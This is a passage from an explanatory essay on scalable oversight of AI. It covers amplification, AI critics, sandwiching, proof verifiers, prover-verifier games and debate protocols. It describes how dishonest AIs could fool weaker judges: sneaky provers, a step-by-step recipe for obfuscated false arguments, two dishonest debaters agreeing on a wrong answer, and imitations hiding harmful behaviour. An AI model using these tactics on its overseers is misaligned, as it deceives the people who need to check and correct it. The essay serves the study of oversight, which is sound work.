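The researchers tested the model on 40 popular books from 2020 and had two people read each book and rate the summaries. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, as some human summaries did, but their average score was well below the human average. Training on only the opening passages and the first summary that joined them worked about as well as training on every level, so the skill carried over to longer stretches of text than the training had covered. Training at the higher levels was disappointing, and the last large model that Wu and colleagues trained this way was noticeably worse than the one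 before it.

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for a character's hand. The chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model had only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. Gradual developments are even harder to capture. If a character's resentment shows only in small details, each may be too minor to include in a chapter summary, and the summary of the book then omits the resentment.

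Full amplification could do better here, because $H$ could ask whether chapter three contains any sign of resentment. But $H$ would first have to suspect it was there, and a person who has seen only the chapter summaries has little reason to. Wu and colleagues thought a model that learned how to divide a book might fix some of these failures, but perhaps not all.

### How errors add up, and what repairs them

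Whole-book summaries scored lower than the summaries at any single level, because they contained the mistakes of every level below. A little arithmetic shows how quickly this can happen. If a task has 64 steps, each step is right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, the chance that all of them are right is

$$0.99^{64}\approx0.53$$

The permutation task has the same structure. Each answer depends on two answers from the level below. If each of those is right with probability $a$, the answer built from them is right with probability $a^2$, and after six levels the probability is $a^{64}$.

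In the 2018 experiment, the helped system was slightly less accurate at each level than $X$ was at the level below, but the errors didn't accumulate. $X$ probably learned the rule behind the mostly correct answers rather than copying the scattered mistakes, much as the chess models did with human blunders. $H$ also caught some errors by giving no answer when the replies didn't fit together, for instance when the point given as next on a route had no link to the starting point.

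Voting can reduce errors further. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes $2^{20}-1$ moves, or just over a million. Their system asked a language model for one move at a time. It kept sampling answers until one was $k$ votes ahead of every other. If the right answer comes up with probability $p$ and a single wrong one accounts for the rest, the right answer wins with probability

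$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

With $p=0.99$ and no voting, a run of a million moves has essentially no chance of finishing without an error. Requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes cuts the error rate to about one in a million per move, so the whole run succeeds about 34% of the time. A lead of four raises that to 99%. The system completed the puzzle without a single error, using only fairly small models.

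Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, requiring a three-vote lead lowers the chance of success to 23%. The proposal in *Pride and Prejudice* is probably an error of this kind, since more copies reading the same short passage would probably make the same mistake. Meyerson and colleagues tried to reduce shared errors by throwing out answers that looked unreliable, such as those in the wrong format. They also decided in advance what counted as a step, which is easy for a puzzle made of moves. They leave open how a system could find a good way to divide a problem by itself.

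Checking each step can help even when good steps are rare. An algorithm in *Verify to Amplify* (2026) asks one or more models for the next step of an argument and has a verifier accept or reject each suggestion. If the verifier rejects them all, the models try again. Suppose each round has at least a 10% chance of producing a good step and the argument has 64 steps. With a verifier that makes no mistakes, allowing up to 88 rounds per step keeps the chance of getting stuck at any point in the argument below 1%. But the algorithm improves its verifier by comparing the verifier's verdicts with those of an oracle that knows whether each step is right. For a problem beyond human ability, people would still need to be able to judge the individual steps.

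Some recent work splits problems into parts, as amplification does, but applies this to problems with checkable answers. In *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one model splits a problem into subquestions, and another model is more likely to solve the problem when given these as hints. The second model then learns to produce the solutions without the hints. Because an automatic check supplies the reward, this is evidence that splitting helps a model learn, but it is little evidence about whether people's way of splitting a problem could replace the check.

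### Ideas that may not divide

Some problems may need an idea that no collection of small answers contains. In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky challenged Christiano with the example of a worker who starts out knowing arithmetic, can master algebra in a day, and stops working at the end of that day. He asked how any number of copies of this worker could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a technique for training neural networks that depends on calculus.

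The workers could do it by blindly carrying out the steps of a much smarter program, but Yudkowsky thought this would defeat the purpose. He compared it to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, where somebody who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. That person can't use the rules to order the food they like. Similarly, the workers' good intentions couldn't influence a plan none of them understood.

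Christiano replied that he had never assumed a system of well-meaning parts must be well-meaning. In his view, systems become dangerous through particular kinds of optimisation. He hoped to start with weak agents that do no such optimisation and combine them without introducing any. He accepted that well-meaning agents could together carry out a harmful search, and that amplification would then have failed.

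He didn't explain how the workers would make the invention. He thought the disagreement was about whether thinking can be divided, and proposed to settle it by finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results. Ought's trials were a step towards such a test, but a single person could do their tasks in minutes, or at most an hour or two.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that amplification has no outside signal, like the result of a Go game, to correct it. Suppose a Go network chooses better moves the longer it runs, but only up to some limit. A second network could learn to produce the first one's later results immediately and continue from there, but it couldn't pass the limit without an outside score. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he didn't consider this a strong objection. He expected people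 to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each person had only a short time.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about how good the imitation has to be. A perfect copy of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the original, but Yudkowsky thought that building one would take an AI so powerful that it was already dangerous. An imperfect copy might do what its trainers could check while also doing something harmful, like a program that solves a Rubik's cube while secretly sending out phone signals. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was unrealistic. He wanted a smarter overseer, produced by amplification, to examine the weaker model's reasoning for such hidden behavior, and he considered this a hard unsolved problem.

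Christiano later argued that language models had weakened Yudkowsky's case because they could imitate people well enough to do useful work long before they were dangerous. A defender of Yudkowsky's view replied that the models of the time couldn't do the difficult thinking in question, and that there was little evidence either way on whether many harmless reasoners could do it by dividing it among themselves.

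Models can now do some of that thinking, but they haven't met the challenge. A program can verify an enormous argument piece by piece without understanding the whole, as Lean did with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But someone who knew the subject helped find that proof. Alpöge says he used an analogy to guide Claude to the right setting. Yudkowsky's workers would have to find that analogy even though none of them knew the subject.

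## Can AI help people judge work they could not judge alone?

Amplification builds the answer to a hard question from parts that people can supply. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* instead proposes dividing up the work of judging the answer. An AI produces the whole answer in its own way, and people use other AIs to help them decide how good it is. With that help, Yudkowsky's workers would only have to recognise a good idea rather than come up with it themselves.

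### Training the reviewers before the author

In recursive reward modelling, the first AI learns a task that people can judge unaided. It then helps them judge a second AI, which learns a harder task and can help them judge a third.

The paper's example is an AI that writes fantasy novels. Without help, the user would have to read every draft in full to reward it. So the user first trains assistants for narrower jobs, such as summarising the plot or describing how the characters develop. For the second job, the user might read a few chapters, compare two accounts of how the heroine changes in them, and pick the better one. These choices train a reward model, which is then used to train the assistant.

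Next, the novelist writes two drafts. The user reads the assistants' reports on both, looks up any passage that sounds odd, and picks a draft. The user's choices train a second reward model, which trains the novelist. Most educated people could do the assistants' jobs even though few of them could write the novel.

The assistants have to check everything that matters. If none of them checks whether the novelist has copied scenes from other books, the reward does nothing to discourage copying. The paper suggests having one AI propose a list of things to check and another look for omissions. The paper does not settle whether the assistants' mistakes would grow from one level to the next.

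### Critics for summaries and code

The simplest assistant is a critic, a model that looks for faults in another model's answer. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to imitate people's criticisms of short summaries. One summary described a story as taking place in a medieval kingdom, and the criticism was that the kingdom is in a video game.

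People then looked for faults in summaries, either alone or with eight suggestions from the critic. They found about 50% more faults with the suggestions. They criticised 78% of the model's own summaries when they had suggestions, compared with 54% when they worked alone.

Some of those extra criticisms could have been wrong, so the researchers also had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Readers found the flaw 45% of the time with the critic's help and 27% of the time without it. The people who had planted the flaws judged 71% of the helped readers' criticisms valid, almost the same as the 73% for unhelped readers.

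OpenAI later tried this on code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Raters can reward a critic properly only if they know whether its criticisms are right. Contractors therefore inserted a bug into code that ChatGPT had written and recorded what it was, so that they knew of at least one real fault when they ranked several critiques of the code.

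CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human contractors did, though the contractors typically had five years' experience with the programming language and spent 50 minutes on each review. On ChatGPT's own mistakes, raters preferred the models' critiques to the human critiques 63% of the time. One program was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir", but it checked only that the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that files in another folder whose name started the same way would also pass the check.

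CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints far more often than people did. Critiques that listed more faults were more likely to include the real one, but also more likely to include a false one. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques helped mostly by removing bad criticisms. The edited critiques contained fewer false claims than CriticGPT's own and caught about as many bugs.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a rater had called "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person who rechecked the answer lowered its rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Part of this difference comes from selection, since the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem, but it is still useful for a critic to pick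 out which answers deserve a second look.

These models are now old, and the experiment didn't answer the main question because McAleese and colleagues didn't train a policy on the improved ratings. They warn that a critic could introduce consistent biases of its own, which would make the training worse.

### Scoring helped amateurs against experts

Researchers can measure whether AI help works only if they know the right answers, and nobody knows them for problems beyond human ability. Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this in 2021, called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants use the model to do the task, or train the model to do it, without help from the experts. The experts then score the result.

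*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports a simple experiment on this question. Participants chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering specialised exam questions, or questions about a 5,000-word story they had five minutes to read. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant did alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did without it.

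The study was small, with five participants and 100 questions per task. The researchers excluded one participant from each task for outperforming the model unaided. An answer key replaced the experts, and participants could question the model but not retrain it. The reading task is a weak stand-in for a problem beyond human ability, because anyone could have read the story in half an hour.

Later studies have used the design for more open-ended work. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), people without enough software expertise direct a strong model, and an expert who took no part judges how well the final document matches what those people wanted. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reached a less encouraging conclusion after two studies of people working with an AI's answers: judges who know the AI is right most of the time are hard to help.

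### Showing raters the evidence but not the verdict

Google DeepMind ran a larger test on checking whether sentences written by its Gemini models are true, a job AI developers already need done. For *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues built an AI checker that searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences and measured its confidence as the share of runs that gave the majority verdict.

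The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and individual human raters judged 75.1% correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right on only 60.5%, while a majority vote of the human raters was right on 71.3%. Giving just those sentences to people raised the overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tried helping the raters with the 280 hard sentences. When raters saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose where the AI was right and fell where it was wrong, so the average barely changed. Seeing only the search results and quotations raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right, and did not lower it where the AI was wrong. With this kind of help and a majority vote, the combined system reached 91.3% accuracy.

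The benefit disappeared in a later round, when the same pool of raters had become more practised. Individuals working alone now judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly. The quotations no longer helped them on the hard sentences, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A developer would therefore have to keep testing whether its assistant still helps. That requires sentences with known answers, which careful human raters had supplied here.

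### Grading the grader

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained one model to write proofs for math contest problems in ordinary language, another to grade the proofs, and a third to evaluate the second model's grading.

They began with the grader, which they call a verifier. Mathematicians scored a sample of AI-written proofs, giving 1 to complete and rigorous proofs, 0.5 to those with minor errors or gaps, and 0 to those with fatal flaws. The verifier read a proof, listed its faults and gave its own score. The verifier's reward was $1-|\hat s-s|$, where $s$ is the mathematicians' score and $\hat s$ is the verifier's.

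A verifier can earn this reward in full by correctly giving a bad proof 0, even if it has invented all the faults on its list. So the mathematicians also scored the verifier's lists, and the researchers used those scores to train a "meta-verifier" to judge whether the faults were real and justified the verifier's grade. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so that a correct grade with made-up reasons earned little. The average quality score of the verifier's lists rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but these scores came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had been trained to get high scores from it.

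Next they trained the proof writer, which had to submit a proof together with an honest assessment of it. Apart from a check on the format, its reward was

$$0.76\,s+0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m$$

where $s$ is now the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ is the writer's own score, and $m$ is the quality of the written assessment. A writer that submits a worthless proof and calls it perfect has $s=0$ and $s'=1$, so it earns nothing. If it admits that the proof fails and explains why, it earns up to 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. The best strategy is therefore to find and fix as many faults as possible before submitting.

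As the writer improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the verifier needed new examples to learn from. Having mathematicians mark every proof would have taken too long, so the verifier examined each proof many times and the meta-verifier checked every fault it reported. A proof received a low score if the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the reports giving that score, and a 1 if it confirmed none of the reported faults. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to people. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human marking entirely, and spot checks found that its labels agreed well with the experts' own.

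Repeated reading helps a verifier catch faults that it sometimes detects, but not kinds of faults that it never recognises. If it detects a particular gap in 10% of readings, the chance that it detects the gap at least once in 64 readings is $1-0.9^{64}$, or 99.9%.

For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Human experts judged that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Its proofs for the problems it solved fully had passed all 64 checks, and it usually identified the real faults in its failed proofs. This is good evidence that AI grading can replace most human grading on problems that mathematicians know how to mark, but weaker evidence about research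 mathematics, where mathematicians might miss the same faults as the verifier.

### Writing for a weaker reader

A developer can also train the AI to write answers that are easier to judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) began by showing why this might be necessary. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school math problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible, and people who had 45 seconds to check each one made more mistakes as training went on.

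They then trained a large model, the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier. In each round, the verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then earned reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. The next verifier trained on these solutions too, so it learned to catch the kinds of wrong solutions that had fooled the previous one.

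Over successive rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. The helpful prover solved more problems, and people judged its solutions more accurately and more quickly, although training had used only the small model's judgements. By the end, its solutions were as easy for people to check as those of the original model, and many more of them were correct. But it still solved fewer problems than the model rewarded only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. They suggest that a model might avoid it by solving the problem in whatever way works and then writing a separate, readable proof.

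The training worked when the verifier had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power in its initial training. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it stopped improving and the solutions were hard to read, perhaps because a sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. Kirchner and colleagues couldn't rule out poor training settings as the cause. But if the lower limit is real, it may also apply to people, whose ability stays the same while models improve.

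The method also needs correct answers, both to train the verifier and to give the prover feedback on which of its solutions are wrong. So it can make checkable work readable, but it has not been shown to work on problems nobody can check.

### If the helper can't be trusted

One objection to using AI to help people judge answers is that if they can't trust the AI that wrote an answer, they have no reason to trust a second AI that tells them whether it is good.

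The usual reply is that people don't need to trust a critic if they can check what it points out. Finding a bug in a long program may take days, but confirming a reported bug may take only a minute. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* compares this to a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once. Known methods can take exponential time to find such a route, but checking one is quick. If the same is true at every level, each helper's work is easier to judge than the work it helps to judge.

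Some evidence suggests that AI can help people judge work they could not judge alone. Shao and colleagues found that models learned to judge a list of faults more easily than to produce one. In the summary experiments, larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise, but their ability to criticise those answers improved faster than the difficulty increased.

People can catch a critic's false claims much more easily than its omissions. They can check a reported bug and find that it doesn't exist, but if the critic leaves out the worst fault, they have nothing to check. Saunders and colleagues found signs of such omissions. Their models could sometimes tell that an answer was flawed but did not explain the flaw, and may not have been able to. This gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. OpenAI trained critics on deliberately planted faults, which teaches them to report the kinds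 of fault that people know how to plant. Debate is another way to discourage omissions, since it rewards the critic for beating the answer's author in a zero-sum game.

People also have to check the evidence. Jain's raters could have looked it up when a verdict was wrong, but many accepted the verdict.

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) worked out when a person can safely accept a claim from an AI that may be trying to deceive them. The person needs a check that has a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the AI says. Suppose an AI claims that a conference schedule meets all 100 of its requirements. If the organiser checks one at random, they will catch a faulty schedule at least 1% of the time. This guarantee is weak, because if the schedule has a single fault, the organiser would need 299 random checks to reduce the chance of missing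 it below 5%, which would take longer than checking all 100 requirements.

Some claims allow much better checks. A standard randomised test for matrix multiplication catches a wrong product at least half the time, so a wrong product passes five tests at most 1/32 of the time, or about 3%. But each extra check is another chance to reject a correct product through human error. Someone who does each check correctly 98% of the time would accept a correct product after five checks about 90% of the time. Nobody knows how to design a check with this kind of guarantee for a city plan or a scientific theory.

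Many methods assume that the helpers are honest. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two strong models try to settle their disagreement before a weaker model judged the answer. The judge was right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% when the two models argued for fixed positions. But the paper assumes that the models reason in good faith, and two dishonest models could agree on a wrong answer.

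### What developers are known to use

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for defending against models that knowingly act against their developers' wishes. AI-assisted judging is part of the first line of defence, and for sufficiently powerful systems the company doesn't plan to rely on human overseers alone. The plan is not a report of how the company trains its models.

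*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) states that there is "no documented case" of frontier AI developers using scalable oversight protocols in production. DeepSeekMath-V2 is close to a counterexample. DeepSeek published the method and released the model, and AI graders replaced human markers in the last rounds of training. But it is a specialised mathematics model, and DeepSeek does not say in its paper whether it trains its general-purpose models this way. Other developers may use similar methods without publishing them, so the lack of documented cases is little evidence of how common the practice is.

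Staff at these companies already depend on AI to judge AI's work less formally. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher says that staff have little choice but to ask a second copy of a model to read what the first one wrote. Bodkin and colleagues think AI could produce more work than people can oversee long before any single piece is too hard for experts to understand. They propose that independent auditors regularly pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI's help. If they can't, development that depends on that work would stop until they can.

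## Does an argument between two AIs favour the truth in theory?

A critic can stay silent about an answer's worst fault without being penalised, unless someone else has a reason to point it out. In debate, another AI has that reason, because two AIs argue over an answer in front of a weaker judge and training rewards whichever one the judge picks. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way to train AIs on questions that people can't judge directly.

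### The rules of the game

Both AIs see a question and state an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A person reads the exchange and picks the winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." One AI's gain is the other's loss. After training, the user can take an AI's answer without running the debate.

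Suppose the question is where the judge should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when neither side expects another statement to change the judge's mind. Alice can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, because she would be conceding that Bali is better than Alaska.

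The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, the best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible, because the opponent would expose a lie. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a particular setting. They also stress that debaters, unlike lawyers, choose what to argue for, so the rules never force them to lie.

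Debates can be short because they follow a single line of argument. The full case for Bali would cover its beaches, weather and cost, with objections to each and replies to the objections, but the debaters pick out the part they think will settle the matter. Go works the same way. A beginner can't tell whether AlphaZero has chosen a good move, but can watch two copies of AlphaZero play on from it and count the score at the end. The full reason the move is good involves every possible continuation, but one game between two strong players is evidence about all of them.

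### Why checking the last step can be enough

Irving and colleagues support this idea with complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory different problems require. They replace the human judge with a program $H$ that can do only quick calculations. "Quick" means the number of steps grows like a fixed power of the question's size $n$, such as $n^2$, rather than exponentially, like $2^n$. The problems $H$ can solve alone form the class P.

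Now let an AI show $H$ a proposed solution. A large sudoku may be very hard to solve, but checking a completed grid is easy. Problems like this, where a correct "yes" comes with a proof that is quick to check, form the class NP. If $H(q,x)=1$ means that $x$ passes the check for question $q$, the answer is yes when

$$\exists x\; H(q,x)=1$$

or in words, when some $x$ passes. Reinforcement learning with a judge who can recognise a good answer is the equivalent in training.

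Some questions have no such proof. To show that White can force a win in two moves, it isn't enough to show one line of play in which White wins, because Black might have had a better reply. An opponent who wants to refute the claim will look for that reply. With one claim and one challenge, the answer is yes when

$$\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)=1$$

meaning that Alice can make some claim $x$ that survives every challenge $y$. Each further exchange adds another "there is a claim such that, for every challenge". If the number of exchanges can grow with the size of the question, perfect debaters can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. This includes perfect play in any game with a reasonable limit on the number of moves. The judge still does only a quick check at the end.

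Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are 78,498 primes below a million, but suppose Alice says there are 78,499. She has to say how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. The two figures must add up to 78,499, so at least one is wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, and Alice has to split that half in the same way. After about 20 splits only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge has checked some addition and tested one number instead of a million. If Alice had told the truth, Bob would have had no false figure to point to.

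Irving and colleagues call this an analogy. They didn't expect real AIs to solve everything in PSPACE, and people aren't programs. In one of their examples, Alice claims that a proof thousands of pages long first goes wrong at a lemma on page 1729. The judge doesn't know what most of the words in the lemma mean, so the debate has to continue until it reaches a single inference anyone with basic logic could check. They expected the example to leave readers uneasy, and asked whether a debater could slip in a step that sounds logical but isn't.

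They also worried that people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and that a debate follows only one line of evidence when many judgements require weighing several. Another worry was that training might cycle. The debaters could become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then one could start lying again.

The example of the primes also assumes that Bob can count the primes himself, because otherwise he wouldn't know which half Alice has miscounted. The PSPACE result assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power, which real debaters don't have.

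### Lies that nobody can locate

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that they had found ways to stop several dishonest tactics in debates between people about physics problems. One tactic was to make an ambiguous statement and later claim whichever meaning was more convenient. They countered this with cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement. The copy doesn't know where the debate went afterwards, so it can't choose the meaning that suits the later argument.

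Researchers could not stop a tactic called the obfuscated argument. A dishonest debater can build a false argument from so many plausible steps that nobody can efficiently find the faulty one, even though both debaters know the conclusion is wrong.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from cryptography. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but there is no known efficient way to find its factors. A dishonest debater can argue that it is prime by choosing a number $X$ and claiming that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below $X$ and none above $X$. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't say which without finding a factor.

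Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could learn to distrust that particular argument, but they also gave a general recipe for building such arguments. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim $F$. She picks a related statement $A$ that is about 50% likely to be true, and makes two claims: "$A$ is true" and "if $A$ is true, then $F$ is true". Because $F$ is false, exactly one of these is false (the second if $A$ is true, otherwise the first). She can then support each claim with two more, worded so that she never has to support a true claim with a false one. Each round doubles the number of claims at the bottom, but only one of them is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024, and Bob has about a 0.1% chance of picking the false one at random.

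An honest argument may also have a thousand steps that all need to be right, and a dishonest Bob can say that one of them must be wrong but that he doesn't know which. When the judge checks a step, they will almost certainly find nothing wrong with it, whichever debater is lying.

An honest expert may have good reasons to distrust an obfuscated argument but be unable to explain them, because they come from experience with many similar problems. Barnes and Christiano thought experts can justifiably be 90% confident of an answer much more often than they can give an argument for it that a layperson could check. They concluded that we can trust a debate only if random checking would find the flaws, which requires an argument that is either short or so robust that only many flaws could make it wrong. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified in this way, and that amplification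 might have the same limit.

### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid obfuscation by making Alice write out her entire argument in steps that a person could check. Bob can find a mistake by going through every step in turn, and the judge checks only the step he points to. The method is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater needs little more computation than the reasoning itself takes, and the judge needs far less. This holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

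In their example, a researcher asks whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice finds the relevant studies, leaves out those with clear flaws in their methods, and analyses the rest. People may disagree about whether a study is flawed, so Alice predicts what share would say it is. If she says three quarters and Bob objects, the judge asks a group of raters. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

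A dishonest Alice could also exploit steps whose outcomes depend on chance. If she chose the outcomes herself, she could pick ones that are each plausible but together lead to a very unlikely conclusion. To prevent this, Alice and Bob each supply a random number, and the two numbers together determine each outcome.

Small errors in Alice's predictions could also add up over a long argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that if every judgement shifts by a small amount, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most $K$ times that amount. The number of human judgements needed grows with $K^2$, so an argument ten times as sensitive needs about a hundred times as many. If $K$ doesn't grow with the length of the argument, neither does the number of judgements.

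The drawback is that someone has to produce the whole argument. For a large program, that means documenting in full how and why each piece works. An AI may also reach an answer through a shortcut that people wouldn't understand, and a version they could check may be too long for the AI to write. Much of the appeal of the 2018 proposal was that debaters would need to spell out only the part they disagreed about.

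### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to splitting claims into parts but gives Bob an easier job. Alice splits her claim into a few subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks an estimate she thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim in turn. A person judges the final claim. Alice earns more the further off Bob's estimate is, but loses the same amount if she gets the direction wrong.

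Suppose one of the ten subclaims in Alice's argument is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, where Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides a flaw in the same way at the next level, his estimate will probably be off by only 0.01, so she earns almost nothing. Alice now has to find a bad estimate, rather than Bob having to find the flaw, and she can't do that reliably because she doesn't know where the flaw is either.

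Code review works in a similar way. A reviewer who can't find a bug can often tell where bugs are likely and ask for tests. If the program fails in a way neither side can identify, Bob can give low probabilities to Alice's claims that it works, and she can't show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for every strategy Alice might use, some Bob can keep her from gaining much by lying, and he doesn't need vastly more computation than she does. But the limit on Bob's computation includes a factor of $q\,2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims at each step. This factor is 128 for two subclaims and over 10 billion for ten, so the guarantee is useful only if Alice splits each claim into very few parts. The proof also constructs Bob with a procedure that requires knowing the true answers, so nobody could run it in practice. Training would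 still have to find a suitable Bob.

An honest Alice finds it harder to win than in the original game, because Bob can defeat a correct but delicate argument by giving low probabilities to many of its subclaims. She is sure to win only if her argument is stable. An argument has stability $\rho$ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability $\rho\epsilon$ of being wrong. If a hundred subclaims all have to be true, $\rho$ is 100. The conclusion could then be certain to be wrong even though each subclaim has only a 1% chance of being wrong, because exactly one subclaim might be false, with each equally likely to be the one. When Alice can't find a stable argument for a true claim, the protocol rejects the claim, because it has no way to distinguish her argument from a false one of the same kind.

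An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error. They also worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol.

### Checking a random piece of evidence

In the protocol that Li and colleagues designed, Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. If Bob can show that her conclusion is too sensitive to those answers, she loses. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random for them to debate next, so he doesn't need to know which of her answers are false.

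Suppose everyone agrees to accept a claim if a majority of the published papers on it are sound and support it. Alice says that two thirds of them do, but in fact no more than half do. She must therefore have misreported at least $2/3-1/2=1/6$ of all the papers. If Bob picks one at random from the two thirds that she listed as supporting the claim, his chance of catching a lie is at least

$$\frac{1/6}{2/3}=\frac14$$

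Now suppose Alice says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim. A single false report would overturn the majority, so Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure. The protocol lets him object to this argument instead, and Alice loses unless she can offer one that is less easily overturned.

To extend this beyond majority votes, Li and colleagues use a measure called fractional block sensitivity, which is the same as stability. Each subclaim gets a weight, chosen so that any set of errors that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity $\rho$ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights under this condition. If the conclusion is false and Bob picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, he has at least a $1/\rho$ chance of picking a false one.

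If Alice lists 66 of the 99 papers as supporting the claim, it takes 17 errors to remove the majority. Each listed paper can therefore have a weight of 1/17, which gives a total weight, or sensitivity, of 66/17, or about 3.9. With more papers, this approaches 4. If she lists only 50, one error is enough, so each must have a weight of 1 and the sensitivity is 50.

In a debate with $d$ levels, Bob has to pick a false subclaim at each level, so he catches a lying Alice with a probability of at least $1/\rho^d$. For a sensitivity of $\rho=4$ and three levels, that is 1 in $4^3=64$, so 191 debates are enough to catch her with 95% probability. Splitting every claim into 99 parts at each of three levels would produce $99^3=970{,}299$ claims at the bottom, far too many to check.

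This guarantee is stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate. It applies to every question, not just on average, and following the rules honestly is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Bob also doesn't have to tailor his strategy to Alice's. However, Alice must still be able to answer all the subclaims she raises.

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if the only way to find out how a person would judge something is to ask. Suppose an argument has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$ at each of its $d$ levels, and all the claims at the bottom are different. To be right with a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$, any method then needs at least

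$$(1-2\varepsilon)\,\rho^d$$

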